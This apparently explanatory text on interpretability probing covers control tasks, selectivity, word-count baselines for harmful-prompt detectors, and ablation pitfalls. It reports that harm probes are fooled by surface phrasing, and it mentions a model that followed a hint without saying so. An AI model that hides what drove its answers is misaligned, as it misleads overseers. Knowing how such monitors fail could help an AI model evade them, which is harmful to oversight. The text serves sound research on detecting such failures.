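Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

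$$S=A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{control}}.$$

In an invented example, a probe must classify whether each of 20 words refers to something dangerous in its context, and 16 of the words also occurred in the training data. In the control task, each word's label is set by a coin flip. A probe that memorizes perfectly gets the 16 familiar words right and, on average, guesses two of the other four correctly, for an expected score of 90%. If the same probe gets 19 words right on the danger task, its selectivity is 95 − 90 = 5 points. A simpler probe that gets 18 right on the danger task and 12 on the control task has a selectivity of 90 − 60 = 30 points. The simpler probe gives better evidence about the vectors, despite its lower accuracy.

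Hewitt and Liang found similar contrasts when they used ELMo, an older language model, to predict parts of speech:

| Vectors | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
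| Static word vectors passed through an untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The selectivity scores suggest that ELMo's second layer learned something about parts of speech, even though the untrained network came within 0.3 points of its accuracy. Random labels were harder to learn from layer 2 than from the untrained network, which means that word identity was harder to recover there. The probe still predicted parts of speech well, so it must have relied more on information other than word identity.

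A probe can also score well by learning which labels are common. If 900 of 1,000 prompts are safe, a probe that always predicts "safe" is 90% accurate. With coin-flip control labels it would score about 50%, giving it a selectivity of 40 points even though it ignores the vectors. Hewitt and Liang avoid this by drawing the random labels with the same frequencies as the real ones. The constant prediction then scores about 90% on both tasks, and selectivity is close to zero. Nadaf used this kind of check on colour probes in six models. The probes had the right colour in their top ten 82–88% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, so Nadaf did not count the colour probes as successes in any of the models.

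Low selectivity can come from the hidden vectors rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although another test had found it to be the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that hidden vectors can't encode random labels. If the vectors identify each word, they already contain what a probe needs to recover any fixed label for that word.

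*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task differs too much from language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by memorizing each word's label. High selectivity therefore rules out memorization of individual words, but the probe may still rely on cues that depend on context, such as the style of a dangerous prompt.

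A more flexible control shuffles the labels in a way that preserves a likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An equivalent control for danger would shuffle labels only among prompts that contain the same alarming word.

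### Comparing a detector with a word count

If the danger readout is meant to detect risky requests, it should beat a simple word-count model on the same text. The usual choice is TF-IDF, which gives each word a value that rises with its count in the prompt and falls with the number of prompts that contain it. A classifier then learns a weight for each word. If this classifier is as accurate as the readout, the answer was available from the prompt's words, and the readout's accuracy isn't evidence that it recovered something the model had computed.

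Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data. But a classifier based on word counts also scored 84–100%, usually above 95%. The researchers then replaced the harmful content and kept the phrasing, for example changing "bomb" to "bread" in "How to make a bomb". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions. When they paraphrased those versions, the probes flagged at most 17%, so the phrasing had caused most of the false alarms.

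The models may still represent harm. The malicious and harmless training prompts came from different datasets, and a probe will use whatever separates them most easily. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. These probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On other datasets the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

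The comparison between hidden-vector detectors and word-count models also depends on the concept and the amount of training data. Lee and Kondor report an AUC of 0.97 for a sentiment detector that uses hidden vectors, against 0.83 for TF-IDF, a word-count model that can't handle phrases such as "not bad". For toxicity, TF-IDF reached 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. Training the word-count model on too few labels can therefore make a detector look better than it is.

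A commenter on Nanda's review of the Jacobian lens reported a similar comparison, with a preregistered standard for success. The test used a released lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 and TF-IDF, which uses weighted word counts, scored 0.690. The difference was too small to meet the commenter's standard. From this single result, it is unclear whether the lens adds anything to word counts.

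The commenter also tested the lens on versions of the questions without hints, keeping the labels from the versions with hints. The commenter described the resulting score of 0.591 as chance, but the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 is entirely above 0.5. If these scores are AUCs, the question alone may help predict whether the model will follow a hint, perhaps because the model follows hints more often on hard questions.

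If the detector beat TF-IDF, word counts could not fully explain its performance. But it might still just be reading the text better than a word count does, as any good language model can. Showing that it detects hidden reasoning therefore also requires comparing it with a separate language model that reads the same transcript.

### When a control removes too much

Matching words on frequency can hide a real computation. The token frequency neurons described earlier change the logits of two equally common words by about the same amount, so subtracting one change from the other leaves almost nothing. If a dangerous situation made the model less certain and pushed it towards common words, a frequency-matched comparison would show almost none of that effect.

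The comparison words may also respond to danger. Suppose " hazard" is matched with " rescue", and a dangerous prompt raises the logit of " hazard" by 3 and that of " rescue" by 2. The corrected effect is only 1, although the prompt strongly affected both words.

Comparing a model with a word-count baseline can also miss computation. If a prompt contains "explosion", TF-IDF and the model may both reach the right label, but that doesn't show that the model relied only on vocabulary. Only prompts whose words suggest a different label from the situation they describe can separate vocabulary effects from computation.

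Removing output directions is riskier still. GPT-2's output vectors span practically the whole space of hidden vectors, so removing all of them would leave almost nothing. Researchers can remove a single direction $w$ instead, as in a method called amnesic probing:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

If removing a direction changes the model's behaviour, that suggests the model used it. But Barez and colleagues warn that the removal may leave some of the information behind or damage other concepts. For example, if the directions for "danger" and "urgent" have a cosine of 0.6, removing "danger" also removes 36% of the squared length of "urgent". A change in behaviour could then come from the damage to "urgent". No change is also inconclusive, because the model may store the information elsewhere.

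The part of a representation aligned with the output may be small and still largely determine the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues also split concept vectors into a Jacobian-lens part and a remainder when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen an item from a category. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping along it brought the replacement item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap along the remainder. Like the experiment with two-step questions, this one favours the lens part by design. Even so, removing the lens part as vocabulary contamination would have discarded most of what determined the model's answer.
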